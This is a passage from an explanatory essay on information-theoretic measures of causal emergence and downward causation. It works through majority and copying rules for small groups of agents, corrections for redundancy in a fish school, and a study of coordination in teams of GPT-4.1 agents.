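These results are often better evidence of decoupling than of downward causation. The paper reports no values of $\Delta$ for them, but the values of $\Gamma$ limit how much downward causation there can be, because a feature's unique information about a part can't exceed its total information about that part. Downward causation is therefore at most 0.049 from the wrist estimate to any one electrode's signal, and at most 0.009 from the patterns to any one cell. In these two cases, the macro features predict their own future well but predict very little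 about any single part.

### Double counting in large groups

The simpler quantities work badly when the parts resemble one another, as members of a group often do. Suppose three agents follow the majority, but we observe them only when they already agree, half the time on 0 and half the time on 1. The majority provides 1 bit of information about agent 1's next opinion. Each agent's current opinion provides the same bit, so $\Delta$ subtracts it three times, giving $\Delta = 1 - 3 = -2$. The synergy is actually zero, because any one agent's current opinion is enough to predict agent 1's next one.

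Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this double counting. Their first correction adds back $n-1$ times the information that all $n$ parts share. Here that is $2 \times 1$ bit, which raises the score from −2 to 0. Further corrections account for information shared by smaller groups of parts.

Sas and colleagues applied the method to six recordings of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a shallow tank. The correction raised the average $\Psi$ from −0.01 to 0.98, so the school's centre did seem to be an emergent feature. $\Delta$ rose only from −1.28 to −1.10. They take this to suggest that there was no downward causation, but a negative $\Delta$ can't rule it out. It is safer to conclude that the test found no downward causation in a real group whose collective behaviour is easy to see.

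The corrections also require choosing a way to calculate redundancy, which the simpler formulas avoid. Researchers have proposed many, and Sas and colleagues use one that measures what all the parts share by how informative the least informative part is. They report that different methods usually give qualitatively similar results. Even with one method, however, the level of correction can change how systems rank by $\Psi$. Among simulated flocks, the one with moderate avoidance had the highest $\Psi$ before correction, but the tightly circling one had the highest after full correction.

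A positive score may also be less remarkable than it seems. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) proves that, on average, synergy increasingly outweighs redundancy in randomly generated systems as they get larger. With eight normally distributed variables, redundancy dominates in fewer than one in a thousand random systems. Synergy alone is therefore weak evidence that a group has organised itself in any interesting way.

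### Three agents, four rules

Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, avoid redundancy among the inputs by setting all the parts independently and at random, as in Hoel's original measure. They define downward causation on agent $j$ as

$$DC_j = EI(x \to x_j') - \sum_i EI(x_i \to x_j')$$

The first term is the information that the complete state $x$ provides about the agent's next state. The second is the sum of the information that each agent, including agent $j$ itself, provides on its own. Yang and colleagues prove that the result is never negative for systems with discrete states.

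With three agents and two opinions, all eight arrangements are equally likely. The following table gives the results in bits for four rules that an agent might follow:

| Rule for the agent's next opinion | All three agents together | The three singly, added up | Downward causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: 1 if an odd number hold 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority of the three | 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Copy one of the three at random | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
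| Always copy agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To check the majority's score, suppose we know only that agent 1 holds opinion 1. Opinion 1 has a majority in three of the four possible arrangements of the other two agents. Our uncertainty about the majority falls from 1 bit to 0.811, so agent 1 provides 0.189 bits. Adding the same amount for each of the three agents gives 0.566 bits, so the score is $1 - 0.566 = 0.434$.

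When an agent copies someone at random, we usually can't be sure what opinion it will hold next, even if we know everyone's current opinion. The complete list of opinions provides 0.311 bits about the copier's next opinion. If one particular agent holds opinion 1, the copier has a 2/3 chance of holding it next, so knowing that agent's opinion provides 0.082 bits. Subtracting this amount once for each of the three agents leaves 0.066 bits.

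Parity scores highest because no agent's opinion gives any information about the parity without all the others. But no society follows such a rule. If a country of 50 million people did, one person's change of mind would reverse everyone's next opinion. A majority scores lower because each member's opinion gives some indication of which side is ahead. Even with 101 agents, majority rule scores about 0.54 bits, little more than half the score for parity. Few social scientists would think that a majority has less influence on people because its members' opinions tend to match it.

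Yang and colleagues divide the score into two components. Of the majority's 0.43 bits, 0.31 come from the way agent 1's opinion combines with those of the other two, since agent 1 decides the result when they disagree. The remaining 0.12 come from what the other two provide jointly. Counting those two as a single household would remove this second component and lower the score to 0.31. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also depends on what we treat as the parts of the system. This is a bigger problem for brain signals, where each electrode may record a mixture of sources, than for people, but a sociologist might still have to choose between individuals and families.

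Setting opinions by coin toss creates a further problem in large groups. With 100 agents, the share holding a given opinion falls between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time. The score would therefore contain very little information about what people do when 80% of the others agree, a much more typical case of pressure to conform. An experimenter could make every share equally likely instead, but then the agents' opinions would be correlated and the redundancy would return. Yang and colleagues accept that researchers still need good grounds for choosing interventions in real systems.

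### Teams of language models

To calculate effective information, researchers also need to know how a system moves from one state to the next, and nobody knows this for a real electorate. Yang and colleagues worked around this problem in a study of air pollution in Hangzhou by training a neural network to predict ozone levels 12 hours ahead and applying their measure to the network. They stress that the results describe the network and are not direct evidence about the atmosphere, partly because they left out data on emissions. A model trained on opinion polls would have the same problem if its data left out, for example, what people had seen on television.

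*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied measures of this family to teams of language-model agents. Ten agents running GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. They didn't know one another's guesses or how many of them there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the total swings above and below the target. They do better if they adopt different roles, as people who play this game learn to do.

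Riedl randomly varied the instructions across 600 teams. Some agents received only the rules, some were also given an invented personality, and some were given a personality and told to think about what the other agents might do. He calculated a version of $\Psi$, with the team's error as the macro feature, and separately measured the synergy between pairs of agents. He then compared the scores with those from shuffled data, in which he broke the link between agents' identities and their guesses or shifted their guesses in time relative to one another.

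Taken together, the teams showed clear signs of synergy, but the evidence for any one team was weak. Only about 3.5% of teams had a $\Psi$ that was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined result for all the teams was still extremely significant, which can happen if many teams score slightly above their shuffled versions. After correction for bias, the evidence was strongest for the teams with plain instructions and weakest, though still significant, for those told to think about the others.

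This order is surprising, because the plain teams were poorly coordinated. The behaviour of three agents together reliably predicted the team's next error only in the teams told to think about others, and three agents predicted it no better than the best pair did. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but teams with more of both did better. A high synergy score therefore doesn't show that a team is working well together.

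Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order in time. His random assignment shows that instructions affect how agents coordinate, but not that the team's total affects its members by any route other than the feedback, which a program calculated and sent to all of them. He compares the agents to particles that respond to an average field rather than to one another. The experiment is a good example of agents responding to a published aggregate, but the synergy scores don't separate that influence from other reasons the agents' guesses might be related.

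### From a score to a cause

A measure that uses only observations can be positive when the whole has no effect on the part. Suppose a television station shows either a debate or a documentary each Monday, with equal probability. The debate leaves Ben and Chloe on opposite sides of a policy, and the documentary leaves them on the same side, which can be either one. David has never met them, but on Tuesday he supports the policy if he saw the documentary and opposes it if he saw the debate. Whether Ben and Chloe agree predicts David's opinion perfectly, although neither of their opinions predicts it alone. If David's opinion on Monday doesn't predict his opinion on Tuesday either, $\Delta$ for this group of three is 1 bit, even though changing Ben's mind would have no effect on David.

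Observations can also miss an influence. Hoel objects that mutual information depends on how much a system happens to vary. If agents who always copy one another all hold opinion 1 throughout a study, their mutual information is zero, because there is nothing to predict.

If we know the true rules, Yang and colleagues' measure avoids both mistakes because it is calculated with everyone's opinions set independently, so David's score would be zero. A positive score then shows that some people's opinions have a joint effect on what an agent does that isn't just the sum of their separate effects. But those people may be only part of the group. If Ana joins a strike only when both her friends do, her score is 0.19 bits, however many other colleagues she has. The formula also doesn't contain an aggregate, so it would give a high score to someone who responded to a complicated pattern of who agreed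 with whom and ignored how many people were on each side.

We can test whether only the number of agents holding each opinion matters by comparing the information in the full list of opinions with the information in the count alone. The two are equal for an agent who follows the majority of three (1 bit) and for one who copies someone at random (0.31 bits), so it makes no difference in these cases who holds which opinion. For an agent who always copies agent 2, the list provides 1 bit and the count only 0.31. This comparison is much closer to Woodward's requirement of realisation independence than the downward causation score is. It also gives a different result for random copying, which has a downward causation score of only 0.07 even though the count contains everything relevant about the group.
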